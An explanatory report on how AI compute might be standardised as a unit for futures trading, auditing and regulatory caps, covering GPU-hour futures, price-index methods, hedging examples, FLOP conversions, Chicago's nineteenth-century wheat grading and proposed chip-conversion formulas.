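# Standard units of AI compute and model capability for trading, auditing and capping

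## What a unit needs in order to be traded, audited or capped

Compute is the processing power that computers supply to programs. In artificial intelligence the word usually means the work of specialised chips, which companies buy or rent in large numbers to build AI models and run them for customers. In August 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures markets in the United States, asked the public how those markets should treat compute. The CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) cites an estimate by Federico Bandi that the chips in place at the end of 2025 provide services worth between $430 billion and $1.3 trillion a year. This threefold range suggests how imprecise measurements of compute still are.

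Compute has no standard unit comparable to the kilowatt-hour for electricity or the barrel of a named crude for oil. Customers rent it by the chip-hour, some firms convert different chips into a common unit, lawmakers count arithmetic operations, and developers bill by the token, a short piece of text. Some proposals call for tradeable allowances under a cap on total compute, and others for scoring what a model can do instead of measuring the hardware. People want a unit in order to trade compute, audit it or cap it. A unit that suits a trader may be useless to a regulator, and much of the disagreement over units comes from people having different purposes in mind.

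### Chips, training runs and tokens

Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do thousands of simple calculations at once and were first built to draw images. A familiar example is the H100, which NVIDIA (2022) presented as the successor to its A100.

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer combines with an input to produce an output. In a training run, the developer feeds the model an enormous quantity of text or other data, and the chips adjust the parameters slightly after each batch to improve the model's predictions. A large run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months. The developer then runs the trained model to answer questions, write code and do other tasks, which engineers call inference. Each answer takes little compute compared with training, but inference continues for as long as customers use the model.

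A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures speed. Chip makers often write "FLOPS" for the speed, so readers have to check which one a figure refers to. Speed depends on precision, the number of bits used to store each number. Using 8 bits instead of 16 makes the numbers less precise, but NVIDIA states that its 8-bit format halves the storage needed and doubles the throughput. No chip sustains its peak speed on a real task, because it spends part of the time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chip achieves on the task.

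A GPU-hour is the use of one chip of a named model for one hour. The customer pays for it whether the chip runs at full capacity or sits idle.

Language models read and write in tokens, which are often shorter than a word, and developers charge for them by the million. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that testers run under stated conditions to compare chips or models, and the results depend heavily on those conditions. On its H100 product page, NVIDIA, which also sells the newer B200, quotes results from the research firm SemiAnalysis for the same model on both chips. The model cost about $0.09 per million tokens on the H100 and about $0.02 on the B200. But the B200 ran NVIDIA's own serving software while the H100 ran a different package, and the speed for each user also differed (55 tokens a second against 66). The 4.5-fold difference in cost therefore reflects the software as well as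 the chip.

### What trading, auditing and capping demand

A futures contract is a promise to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date. Strangers can trade these contracts only if they don't have to inspect the goods, which requires the units to be fungible, meaning that a buyer does not care which one arrives. In a 1982 judgment that the CFTC quotes, the US Supreme Court explained that exchanges wrote standard terms for quantity, quality, and time and place of delivery, after which "the only variable was price".

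Both sides also have to trust that price. Trust matters most when a contract is settled in cash, meaning that one side pays the other the price difference and no compute is delivered. The CFTC expects most compute contracts to start that way. Under its guidance, the settlement price should be reliable, public and timely, and should come from a market with enough trading to resist manipulation. The agency's preliminary view is that compute may not yet have the fungibility, standardisation or liquidity that commodities with futures markets usually have. Suppliers and customers negotiate most deals privately, and prices vary widely by provider, region and form of contract. *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* (Chmiel, 2026) reported that CME Group planned to launch two futures on GPU rental prices on October 5, without waiting for the CFTC to resolve these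 questions.

An auditor needs a measurement that a second party can repeat with the same result, within a known margin. This requires a written procedure, access to the machines and an instrument that the company under audit does not control. The chips do not have to be interchangeable. A log of 10,000 chips of a named model running for thirty days may be auditable even if no trader would swap those hours for anyone else's. A price can look credible and still be impossible to audit, and the CFTC asks whether it should allow a contract to settle on data that it may be unable to observe or verify.

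A cap requires a unit whose amounts can be added together. A firm that trains two models with 10^24 FLOP each has used 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which a regulator can subtract from a total. Test scores cannot be added this way, because two models that each answer half the questions are not equivalent to one that answers them all.

The quantity must also be hard to disguise, especially under a cap. In a market, the seller of compute wants the measured amount to be high and the buyer wants it to be low, so each has a reason to check the other. Under a cap, the company wants a low measurement, and only the regulator has a reason to check it. The company can report one training run as several, or move some of the work to chips that the regulator does not know about.

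Finally, the quantity has to rise and fall with whatever the cap is meant to limit. Inspectors could count chips and add up the totals, but each new generation does more work per chip, so a fixed cap on their number would allow more computing every few years. Some laws already place extra duties on developers who exceed a compute threshold, and it is similarly uncertain whether more operations make a model more dangerous.

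### Ways of fixing a standard

Grading sorts a varied good into classes and treats everything within a class as equal, as a grain exchange does with No. 2 wheat. A reference object supplies the unit directly. Until 2019, the kilogram was the mass of one metal cylinder in a vault outside Paris. A performance test measures the result on a set task. The Top500 list, for example, ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve a large system of linear equations. A price index leaves the good itself unstandardised and standardises only the final number, such as the average price customers paid to rent a B200 for an hour. Legislators can also fix a unit by writing a formula into law, as climate rules do when they set the multiplier for converting tonnes of methane into tonnes of carbon dioxide.

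Proposals for compute often combine grades, indexes and formulas. For example, a future on H100 rental prices uses the chip's name as a grade and settles against an index. The choice of method also determines who has discretion. With a grade, the inspector has it. With an index, the publisher has it, because the publisher picks which deals to count. With a formula, whoever may amend it has discretion, which matters because chips change so fast.

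### How Chicago made wheat interchangeable

The Chicago wheat trade of the 1850s shows how grading works and what its drawbacks are. Until mid-century, farmers shipped wheat in sacks. The historian William Cronon (2015) points out in *Nature's Metropolis* that an Illinois family could have sent a load to New York and found the same wheat, still in its own sacks, in a Manhattan warehouse weeks later. Railways and the steam-powered grain elevator ended that. An elevator was a tall warehouse where a belt of buckets lifted loose grain to the top and chutes dropped it into bins. Half-empty bins cost elevator owners money, so they wanted to mix different farmers' wheat, but each load still had its own owner. According to American Heritage's *1848 One Hundred and Fifty Years Ago* (1998), before 1856 a dealer either stored his grain separately or let the elevator mix it and risked getting back worse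 grain.

The Chicago Board of Trade, a private association of merchants, began by pressing the city, from 1854, to define the bushel by weight instead of volume, because grain elevators weighed the grain as it passed through. Some members wanted a bushel of shelled corn to weigh 60 pounds and others 56. For several years the city used both, with two sets of prices, until the 60-pound bushel became the standard.

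In 1856 the Chicago Board of Trade named three categories of wheat (white winter, red winter and spring) and set a quality standard for each. A farmer who delivered spring wheat got a receipt, and whoever returned the receipt got an equal quantity of the same grade, though not the same wheat. The receipt could change hands dozens of times while the grain stayed in storage. A New York dealer could order 5,000 bushels by telegraph without seeing a sample. In 1865 the Board adopted its first formal rules for futures.

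Chicago's first wheat grades were too coarse. They put all spring wheat in a single class, so clean wheat still sold for no more than dirty wheat. Farmers did not bother to clean their wheat, and some added chaff for the weight. Merchants began selling Chicago wheat in New York as "Milwaukee Club", a better Wisconsin grade. One newspaper reported that they appeared to sell four times as much Milwaukee Club as Wisconsin had grown.

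From 1857 the Board split spring wheat into Club, No. 1 and No. 2, then added a bottom class, Rejected, and by 1860 it had ten grades for wheat alone. It also found that it needed an audit, and in 1857 it resolved to appoint a grain inspector. For a while it tried to work with inspectors paid by the elevators, but it gave that up and in 1860 told the chief inspector to hire and train his own staff, who could enter the warehouses and check the bins. A state charter of 1859 had already made the judgments of the Board's inspectors binding on its members. The trade in receipts would not have lasted long without the inspectors, since a receipt was worth only what the buyer could expect to find in the bin.

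A receipt for No. 2 spring wheat recorded the class and quantity, but not the farm or where the wheat fell within the class. In 1860, No. 1 spring had to weigh more than 59 pounds to the bushel and No. 2 from 56 to 59, and anything lighter was Rejected. Wheat varied continuously in weight, but its price jumped at the grade boundaries. Falling an ounce below 56 pounds instead of an ounce above it could lower the price by ten cents or more a bushel, or at least $50 on a crop of 500 bushels, while a difference of nearly three pounds within No. 2 made no difference to the price. The Board admitted that a very good carload and a very poor one of the same grade might differ by several cents a bushel in actual value.

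The elevator owners collected that difference. In Cronon's example, an elevator takes in 1,000 bushels of No. 2 wheat at 59 pounds a bushel and 1,000 bushels of Rejected at 55. The mixture is 2,000 bushels at 57 pounds, all of which counts as No. 2. If No. 2 sells for ten cents a bushel more than Rejected, the owner gains $100. Farmers regarded this as theft but had trouble saying what had been stolen. With fewer grades, each covered a wider range of quality, which made mixing more profitable. But dividing wheat into grades also caused harm, because wheat of one grade could not settle a contract for another. A speculator could therefore buy up a single grade and squeeze the people who had promised to deliver it.

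Anyone who defines a grade for compute must likewise decide how much variation to allow within it. But compute can't be stored like the wheat behind a Chicago receipt. The receipt's owner could wait for a better price, whereas an hour of unused chip time is lost. In this respect compute is closer to electricity, which the CFTC mentions among its precedents.

### From GPU-hours to operations

Converting GPU-hours into FLOP takes only multiplication, provided that one knows which numbers to multiply. For the H100 in its SXM form, the version for large servers, NVIDIA lists 1,979 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, with an asterisk. The asterisk stands for sparsity, a technique that doubles the chip's rate by exploiting a regular pattern of zeros in the model. The University of Tübingen, which runs H100s in its own cluster, spells out that the values without sparsity are half as large.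 Ordinary "dense" arithmetic therefore has a peak of about 989 trillion operations a second. (The round 1,000 trillion in NVIDIA's announcement of 2022 was a preliminary estimate.)

Take a training run of 10^25 FLOP, the threshold that the European Union wrote into its AI Act in 2024, and assume a utilisation of 40%:

- 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 3,600 seconds ≈ 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour at peak speed
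- 3.6 × 10^18 × 0.40 ≈ 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour of real work
- 10^25 ÷ (1.4 × 10^18) ≈ 7 million GPU-hours

Ten thousand chips would need about 29 days. That answer depends on the assumed 40%, the precision and the version of the chip. The PCIe version of the H100, for example, has a 16-bit peak of 1,513 trillion operations a second with sparsity, or about 756 trillion without.

| Millions of GPU-hours for 10^25 FLOP (dense) | 30% utilisation | 40% utilisation | 50% utilisation |
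|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM, 16-bit | 9.4 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| H100 SXM, 8-bit | 4.7 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| H100 PCIe, 16-bit | 12.2 | 9.2 | 7.3 |

The largest figure is more than four times the smallest, though all of them are for the same number of operations on a chip with the same name. A supplier who has promised "an H100" and owns both versions has an incentive to deliver the PCIe card, much as a grain elevator owner filled out No. 2 wheat with the lightest grain that would pass.

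Precision also affects how much computation a GPU-hour limit allows. A limit of 7 million GPU-hours would stop a 16-bit run at 10^25 FLOP but let an 8-bit run reach twice that. A limit in FLOP closes this gap but counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations as equal. Real runs may also fall between the rows of the table, because the H100 can switch between 8 and 16 bits from one layer to the next. A reader who mistakes the 1,979 with the asterisk for a dense 16-bit speed will calculate 3.5 million hours. That is also the correct answer for an 8-bit run, so no one can detect the mistake from the total alone.

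Utilisation matters most to an inspector. Suppose a company's rental bills show 7 million GPU-hours on SXM chips at 16 bits. If the company reports a utilisation of 30%, the inspector will calculate about 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, well under the threshold. At 40%, the same bills put the run almost exactly at the threshold. The bills are easy to check, but the utilisation comes from the company's own records unless someone else has measured it.

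## The case for trading a named chip by the hour

A company that rents H100s pays by the chip and the hour, however heavily it uses the chips, so it doesn't have to count operations. CME Group, Intercontinental Exchange (ICE) and several smaller exchanges want to offer futures based on these hourly prices. The chip's name would serve as the grade, an index firm would publish the hourly price of renting that chip, and the contracts would settle in cash.

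The people who make this case stand to profit from the trading. Exchanges charge a fee on every contract, and index firms sell their data. Don Wilson, for example, predicts that compute will become the largest commodity in the world, and DRW, the trading firm he founded, backs Silicon Data, the firm behind CME's index (Markets Media, 2026).

### The chip's name as the grade

The main attraction of the GPU-hour is that buyers and sellers already use it. Nobody has to agree how many H100s a B200 is worth, because each chip gets its own contract. The exchange also doesn't need inspectors, as Chicago's grain trade did, because a cash-settled contract doesn't deliver a machine to the buyer. Firms that want to trade the capacity itself have more to define first. The trading company OneChronos is planning auctions of GPU time with Auctionomics, a market-design firm co-founded by the economist Paul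 Milgrom. The head of Auctionomics said her team had spent much of its time "defining what is exactly for sale" (Jacobs, *Startup and Nobel laureate collaborate to create GPU financial exchange*).

Brett Harrison, the founder of the exchange group Architect, concedes that an "H100 hour" can refer to many different goods. The chip may be the SXM or the PCIe version, and it may be in America or Asia. It may be rented from a hyperscaler (a giant cloud company such as Amazon or Google) or a neocloud (a younger company that mainly rents out AI chips). But he argues in Markets Media that a hedge only has to remove enough risk to be worth its cost. Buyers can draw natural gas at about 130 places around the United States, yet the standard futures contract uses the price at just one of them, Henry Hub. Electricity also has standardised futures, despite having thousands of local prices. The comparison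 holds to the extent that rental prices for different H100s rise and fall together.

Supporters expect the published price to help even firms that never trade a contract. Carmen Li, who runs Silicon Data, said in CME Group's (2026) announcement that two companies could pay "wildly different prices" for the same capacity without knowing which had the better deal. With a benchmark, each could compare its quote with the published price.

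Cheaper borrowing may be the stronger argument. The main protection against price swings is now the offtake agreement, in which a customer commits to renting capacity for several years. Architect Financial Technologies (2026) argues that customers commit for longer than they want, providers give up the better margins on shorter deals, and lenders finance few projects without a large, creditworthy customer on the contract. If futures existed, a small neocloud could sell them to fix part of its rental income in advance, then use that income to seek a loan. Galaxy, an investor in the index firm Ornn, likewise argues in *Backing Ornn* that financing stays expensive without a trusted price and a way to hedge it.

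Harrison's forecast of the market's size is weaker. He notes that yearly futures turnover is about 2.5 times annual production in electricity and 15 to 18 times in crude oil. He guesses that compute will fall between the two and forecasts turnover of $10 trillion a year by the end of the decade, five times the $2 trillion he expects companies to invest in compute in 2030. But that investment buys machines that will run for years, so it isn't the value of one year's output, and owners use many of their chips themselves instead of renting them out.

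### The planned contracts

CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) describes one future on Silicon Data's H100 rental index and another on its B200 index. Each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, or one chip for an average month. Traders quote the price in dollars per GPU-hour. The smallest price move (the tick) is one cent, or $7.30 per contract. At an index price of $2.50, a contract covers $1,825 of rent. CME would charge a non-member $5.50 to trade it electronically and $1.35 to settle it in cash, a total of just under 0.4% of that rent.

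CME would list a contract for each of the next 36 months, and trading in each would stop on the last business day of its month. A developer planning a training run for next autumn could buy contracts for those months now, and a neocloud could sell contracts for all 36 months. The indexes track hourly on-demand rental prices at neoclouds and exclude hyperscalers, according to CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy*.

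ICE plans cash-settled futures on the Ornn Compute Price Index, which Ornn builds only from completed transactions. Innermost Loop, a newsletter whose author helped create Ornn, explains that such futures settle on a volume-weighted average over the whole contract period, as electricity futures do. Averaging suits a good that customers use up hour by hour, and it blunts sudden spikes. If equal volumes trade each day, a one-dollar jump on a single day moves a 30-day average by about three cents.

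Nodal Exchange (2026), which specialises in electricity futures, chose indexes from Compute Desk. Compute Desk collects prices from private deals, and its backers include the AI developer Anthropic. Nodal argues that data-centre operators could hedge compute and power in the same place.

Architect also uses Compute Desk's indexes but wants to let traders turn a future into real capacity. Architect Financial Technologies (2026) began the year planning perpetual futures, which have no expiry date, on Ornn's indexes for GPUs and memory chips. Its later scheme, ComputeConnect, uses exchange for physical, in which two parties swap a futures position for the good itself. The holder of a future requests capacity, and providers in the network respond. Published tables set standard price differences by chip version, memory and location. If a table put one region fifteen cents above the standard chip,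 a buyer who wanted capacity there would pay the futures price plus fifteen cents. Architect then books the futures side of the swap on its exchange, and Compute Desk's platform handles the delivery.

| Exchange and index firm | Chips | Prices behind the index | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CME, Silicon Data | H100, B200 | On-demand rents at neoclouds | Cash |
| ICE, Ornn | H100, H200, B200, RTX 5090, possibly others | Completed spot transactions | Cash, on an average |
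| Architect, Compute Desk | H100, H200, B200, B300 | Private transactions | Cash, or conversion into capacity |
| Nodal, Compute Desk | Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations | Private transactions, blended | Cash |

Conversion ties the future's price to the price of real capacity. If the future were much cheaper as expiry approached, firms would buy futures and convert them, which would push the price up. But a commentator quoted in Markets Media as MoonRunner warns that the scheme needs providers and financial traders to join at about the same time. ICE plans a second contract, on an index from the firm NATIVX that adjusts compute prices for energy. The American contracts were still awaiting regulatory approval when Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* surveyed the field, though Compute Desk (2026) announced in December that futures on its indexes had begun trading on a venue regulated in Cyprus.

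### From listed prices to an index

Index firms differ in how much of their method they disclose. CF Benchmarks' *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026), a draft, gives every step and every parameter. It prices one H100 SXM chip rented on demand, which means by the hour and without a commitment, and it draws on fifteen providers. Once an hour, the firm would do the following:

1. Collect the listed prices through the data feeds of providers and marketplaces.
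2. Convert each one to the price of a single chip for an hour, so that a server with eight H100s at $20 an hour becomes a quote of $2.50.
3. Delete duplicate listings of the same machine, and drop machines that a marketplace has not verified. If a feed fails, keep its last price for up to 24 hours.
4. Average each provider's quotes, and exclude any provider whose average has moved by more than 33% since the last one that the firm accepted.
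5. Find the median of the remaining averages, and exclude any provider more than 60% away from it.
6. Take the mean of all the quotes that are left, after cutting any provider with over 25% of them back to 25% of the weight. If fewer than five providers remain, publish the previous value again.

The weight limit can change the index substantially. Suppose that 100 quotes survive the checks, 40 from one marketplace at $2.00 and 12 from each of five neoclouds at $3.00. A plain mean gives $2.60. With the limit, the marketplace counts for only a quarter of the weight and the index rises to $2.75. On a 730-hour contract, the 15-cent difference would be worth $109.50. A provider can still exceed the limit, because the firm redistributes the excess weight only once. If the marketplace still had 40 of the 100 quotes, another provider with 24 would end up with 30% of the weight.

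The check in the fourth step guards against typing errors, but it can also exclude a provider whose price has really risen. If every provider charges $2.00 and one raises its price to $2.80, the 40% jump excludes that provider. It can return only when its price is within 30% of the median, so it must either wait for the others to reach about $2.15 or lower its own price. In the meantime the index stays at $2.00. Such jumps are normal. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) describes how providers leave an on-demand price unchanged for long periods, let the share of rented chips vary, and then change the price all at once.

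Other firms build their price indexes differently. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* includes the hyperscalers and gives them more weight than neoclouds. It uses only one price per provider each hour, and for the H100 it blends in contract prices from its analysts' surveys. Silicon Data publishes a daily average. According to *A Price Index Could Clarify Opaque GPU Rental Costs for AI*, the company's H100 index drew on more than 30 sources when it began in 2025, and Newcomer later put the number at around 100. Silicon Data (2025) adjusts for the many configurations in which providers rent out the H100.

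An index of completed deals, such as Ornn's, doesn't rely on listed prices that no one may accept. But it needs enough deals each day to calculate an average, and someone has to collect the prices from the parties.

### On-demand and reserved capacity

An on-demand index leaves out most of the market. SemiAnalysis, which also sells rental data and helps arrange deals, reports that customers rent most GPU capacity on contracts of six months or longer. AI laboratories dominate the longest contracts, which run for four or five years. Compute Desk designed its reserved-capacity indexes for this part of the market and builds them from private bulk-capacity transactions that it has verified.

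Reserved hours usually cost less, because the customer carries the risk of not needing them. SemiAnalysis publishes both kinds of price for the H100, as ranges that cover the middle half of the market, alongside its composite index:

| H100, dollars per GPU-hour | Composite index | On-demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 3.60 | 2.70–3.00 | 1.80–2.10 |
| July 2025 | 2.79 | 2.25–3.00 | 1.70–2.00 |
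| October 2025 | 2.84 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | 2.82 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | Sold out | 2.00–2.70 |

H100 rents fell for most of 2025, as nearly everyone had expected for an ageing chip, and then rose. SemiAnalysis's one-year H100 index climbed almost 40%, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis attributes the shortage to growing use of AI agents, image and video generation and openly available models, and to more expensive memory, which delayed new servers. Yet the composite index fell four cents over the same five months. By February on-demand capacity had sold out and customers who held some would not give it back, so its list price was a poor guide to what compute cost.

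Prices of completed short-term deals moved much further. Semafor reported in the spring of 2026, using Ornn's data, that the H100's rental price had risen 63% in a month and that the price of renting Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips had doubled since February. daily.dev (2026) reports a smaller Blackwell increase of 48% between February and April. According to LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows* (2026), Ornn's H100 price peaked at $2.94 on May 25 and then fell by 3% to 9%. The H100 rental market of early 2026 therefore looked flat, steadily rising or sharply rising, depending on the price series.

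### Who would hedge

Axios' *The push to create a futures market for AI compute* (2026) compares the buyers of these futures to an airline that buys oil futures to manage its fuel costs, and the sellers to a farmer who sells soybean futures in case prices fall. A developer that will need chips in six months would buy, and a neocloud with capacity to rent out would sell. The market needs some people who worry that prices will rise and others who worry that they will fall, and until late 2025 few worried about a rise. Wayne Nelms, a co-founder of Ornn, told Semafor that when the company began, everyone asked him why the cost of compute would ever go up.

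It is less clear that the largest companies would take part. A laboratory that has fixed its rental price for five years has little price risk left to hedge, and the same is true of its compute provider. Even Wilson, whose firm backs Silicon Data, has said that hyperscalers benefit from opaque prices bundled with other services. Semafor judges that without such commercial users the market would amount to gambling. The most likely customers are therefore firms that rent for months rather than years and have to renew at whatever the price is then.

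### A hedge on 1,000 chips

Suppose a firm will need 1,000 H100s for a month, or 730,000 GPU-hours, and expects to pay $2.20 an hour. The index is at $2.50, and the firm buys 1,000 contracts at that price. By the time it rents the chips, the index has risen by $0.50, to $3.00, but the firm's own rent has risen by $0.70, to $2.90.

- Gain on the futures: $0.50 × 730 = $365 per contract, or $365,000 in all
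- Extra rent: $0.70 × 730 = $511 per chip, or $511,000 in all
- Uncovered: $511 − $365 = $146 per contract, or $146,000 in all

The hedge has covered 71% of the increase, so the firm pays the equivalent of $2.40 an hour instead of the planned $2.20. The gap between a hedger's own price and the index is called the basis, and the risk that this gap changes is called basis risk. Here the firm's rent began $0.30 below the index and ended $0.10 below it. That $0.20 change over 730 hours accounts for the $146 the hedge did not cover. A change in the basis can also help the firm. If its rent had risen by only $0.30, the futures would have earned $146 per contract more than the firm needed.

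If the firm knew that its rent always moved 1.4 times as much as the index, it could buy 1,400 contracts and cover the whole $511,000. Without that knowledge, the larger position adds risk, because if the index fell by $0.50 and the firm's rent did not change, the firm would lose $511,000 on the futures and save nothing on rent.

Harrison claims that a hedge only has to be good enough, and one measure of its quality is the share of the variance in the firm's costs that it removes. For a hedge of the best possible size, that share is the square of the correlation between changes in the index and changes in the firm's rent. The hedge removes 81% of the variance if the correlation is 0.9, but only 25% if it is 0.5.

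The SemiAnalysis figures show how poor the match can be. Between January and March 2026, the midpoint of the range for one-year contracts rose from about $1.78 to $2.35 an hour, adding roughly $420 a month to the rent of each chip, while the composite index fell by two cents. A firm that had hedged with futures settled against the composite would have lost about $15 per contract when it needed a gain of $420. Two months of one series are weak evidence about the indexes the exchanges have chosen, but a firm that signs yearly contracts has good reason to prefer a reserved-capacity index to an on-demand one.

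Exchanges can reduce basis risk by listing more contracts, each for a narrower good. Nodal already offers over 1,000 electricity contracts covering hundreds of locations. But each extra contract splits the same buyers and sellers into smaller groups, and a contract with few traders is expensive to use and easier to squeeze, as Chicago's merchants found when they added more grades of wheat. Architect tries to avoid this with one widely traded contract for each chip and tables of price differences for making adjustments at delivery.

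## The case for converting all hardware into one unit

All the chips that exchanges have so far named for their futures come from NVIDIA. The owner of a data centre full of AMD or Huawei chips could hedge with these contracts only if its rents moved with those of NVIDIA chips. NVIDIA also decides how long each chip stays in production and what replaces it. Supporters of a common unit argue that customers want computation and care little who made the chip, so each chip should count for as many units as it can supply.

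An official register of the compute that a company or country owns needs a common unit even more than a market does. An exchange can list H100s and B200s separately, but an official who wants to know whether a company's compute has grown has to add them together.

The question is most pressing in China, where data centres mix imported chips with domestic ones from several makers. CAICT, a think tank under the country's industry ministry, names this variety among the problems holding the industry back in its report on AI computing services, *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026). Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) work for KunlunMeta, a Shanghai company that sells compute in its own unit. In *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute*, they argue that domestic chips need a fair conversion rate more than they need to match the specifications of flagship foreign chips.

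### Counting by peak speed

The simplest conversion divides one chip's peak speed by another's. AMD's MI300X has a dense 16-bit peak of 1,307 trillion operations a second, against 989 trillion for NVIDIA's H100 SXM, so it counts as 1.32 H100s. The H20, which NVIDIA slowed down for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules, reaches 148 trillion and counts as 0.15. Ten thousand MI300Xs and ten thousand H20s therefore make about 14,700 H100-equivalents. The same unit can put the GPU clusters in a dataset kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation, on one scale.

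Anyone with the datasheets can repeat this calculation, and the results for different chips can be added together. Multiplying them by time and utilisation gives FLOP, so a register of chips can be compared with the thresholds in law. But everyone has to use dense speeds, because dividing the MI300X's dense peak by the H100's sparse one gives 0.66 instead of 1.32.

Converting chips by peak speed leaves out every other difference between them. NVIDIA's H200 counts as exactly one H100 because the two have the same peak speed, even though the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80 and reads it at 4,800 gigabytes a second instead of 3,350.

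The Chinese company DataCanvas uses a fixed number in place of a reference chip. In the magazine Digital Economy (2024), it defined "one degree of compute" as 312 trillion operations a second for one hour, or about 1.1 × 10^18 operations. The name comes from electricity, since Chinese speakers call a kilowatt-hour a degree. An H100 SXM at its peak supplies 3.2 degrees an hour. The rate of 312 trillion is the dense 16-bit peak of NVIDIA's A100, so a degree is effectively an A100-hour, but its meaning will stay the same when A100s are no longer in use. The magazine's definition doesn't specify a precision, but Li and colleagues give it as 16 bits. They also report that DataCanvas already bills customers in degrees and counts tokens separately as output.

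Chinese officials measure compute in operations per second at 32-bit precision. The Beijing Municipal Government defines a data centre's compute as the capacity of its ordinary processors plus that of its GPUs and similar chips. It equates one exaflop, or 10^18 operations per second, with about five Tianhe-2A supercomputers or two million laptops. CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* put the country's total at 135 exaflops. MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* then set national targets for 2023 to 2025. According to Li and colleagues, operators report their capacity every quarter and inspectors visit at least a tenth of the machine rooms.

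A 32-bit scale suits ordinary servers better than AI chips. Developers train and run most AI models at 16 bits or fewer. The H100 SXM does 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations a second, about a fifteenth of its 16-bit peak. A country's total in 32-bit operations is therefore a poor guide to how much AI work it could do.

Two Chinese standards from 2026 go further. YD/T 6693-2026, a telecoms industry standard in force since June, classifies the different kinds of hardware in a computing network and lists indicators for assessing, connecting and operating equipment, but it sets no reference chip. GB/T 47514-2026, a national standard on metering methods for distributed computing, takes effect on November 1. Li and colleagues describe it in their comparison tables as counting theoretical 32-bit peaks, but in their reference list as covering static and runtime measurement and conversion between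 different kinds of hardware. They relied on public abstracts and scope clauses and had not yet compared the full texts of the two standards. China will soon have a national method for converting chips if the fuller description is right, and otherwise a more formal version of the count it already makes.

### Several unrelated units called SCU

At least four organisations or authors had already proposed a "standard compute unit" or "standardised compute unit" (SCU) when KunlunMeta added its own. Li and colleagues give these definitions:

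| Proposer | One SCU | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| CME and Silicon Data | One H100 at 16 bits for an hour, with preset factors for other chips | Futures |
| E. Kohlenberg | A weighted sum of processor speeds, memory size and memory bandwidth, with the H100 at 1.00 | Clearing contracts |
| Symmetric Research | A cluster's capacity, adjusted for its mix of jobs, losses between chips and energy use | Valuing data centres as collateral |
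| Tianyi Cloud (China Telecom) | The speed of one reference GPU multiplied by its bandwidth, with weights that change by task | Matching jobs to machines |
| KunlunMeta | A weighted sum of five specifications, adjusted for losses in operation | Scheduling and billing |

A contract for 1,000 SCU therefore means nothing until the parties say whose SCU they are using.

Li and colleagues write in their introduction that CME's futures use an SCU to convert between chips. CME's own listing notice has no such conversion, since each chip has its own contract. CME still came closer than any other exchange to trading a converted unit. According to the preprint's list of references, the first announcements, in May 2026, mentioned contracts in SCU, but the final terms replaced them with GPU-hours.

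Kohlenberg's unit shows how easily a weighted sum goes wrong. As Li and colleagues reproduce it, he gives a weight of 0.50 to GPU speed, 0.10 to the speed of the server's ordinary processor, 0.20 to memory size and 0.20 to memory bandwidth. To set the H100 at 1.00, he divides every chip's total by the H100's:

0.50 × 989 + 0.10 × 120 + 0.20 × 80 + 0.20 × 3,350 = 1,192.5

These terms are in trillions of operations a second, gigabytes, and gigabytes a second, so the size of each number matters as much as its weight. Bandwidth contributes 670 of the 1,192.5, or 56%, while memory size, which has the same weight, contributes 16, or just over 1%. If Kohlenberg had written the bandwidth as 3.35 terabytes a second, its share would have been about 0.1%.

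NATIVX, the firm behind ICE's planned energy-adjusted contract, has proposed a related unit, the "normalised compute unit", defined as 20 kilowatt-hours of certified, delivered computing. Energy is easy to meter, but chips differ in how many operations they perform per kilowatt-hour. An H100 running at its rated 700 watts uses 20 kilowatt-hours in about 29 hours. Huawei's Ascend 910B takes 50 hours at 400 watts and, with both chips at peak speed, completes only two thirds as many operations on the same energy.

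### The weighted formula

Li and colleagues avoid Kohlenberg's problem by dividing each specification by the H100's before they weight it:

S = a × F/989 + b × M/80 + c × B/3,350 + d × I/900 + e × E

F is the chip's peak dense 16-bit speed in trillions of operations a second, and M is its memory in gigabytes. B is its memory bandwidth and I is the bandwidth of its links to other chips, both in gigabytes a second. E is its peak speed per watt relative to the H100's. The five weights add up to 1, so the H100 scores 1.00. Any other chip could serve as the reference, and dividing every score by the same number would not change the ratios between chips.

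The weights matter much more. The D-PIN unit (named after KunlunMeta's "distributed physical infrastructure network") uses weights of 0.35, 0.20, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05, which its designers describe as values from industry experience. A Chinese buyer choosing between the H20 and the Ascend 910B could score both chips with those weights or with a set that puts 80% on speed. Huawei publishes no chip-level specifications for the 910B, so the chip's figures are outside estimates, and its speed is uncertain by about 6%.

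| | H20 relative to H100 | Ascend 910B relative to H100 | D-PIN weight | Speed-heavy weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Memory size | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.19 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Links between chips | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Speed per watt | 0.26 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

- D-PIN weights: H20 = 0.75, Ascend 910B = 0.51
- Speed-heavy weights: H20 = 0.30, Ascend 910B = 0.42

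An H20 is worth almost one and a half Ascends under the D-PIN weights, but less than three quarters of one under the speed-heavy weights.

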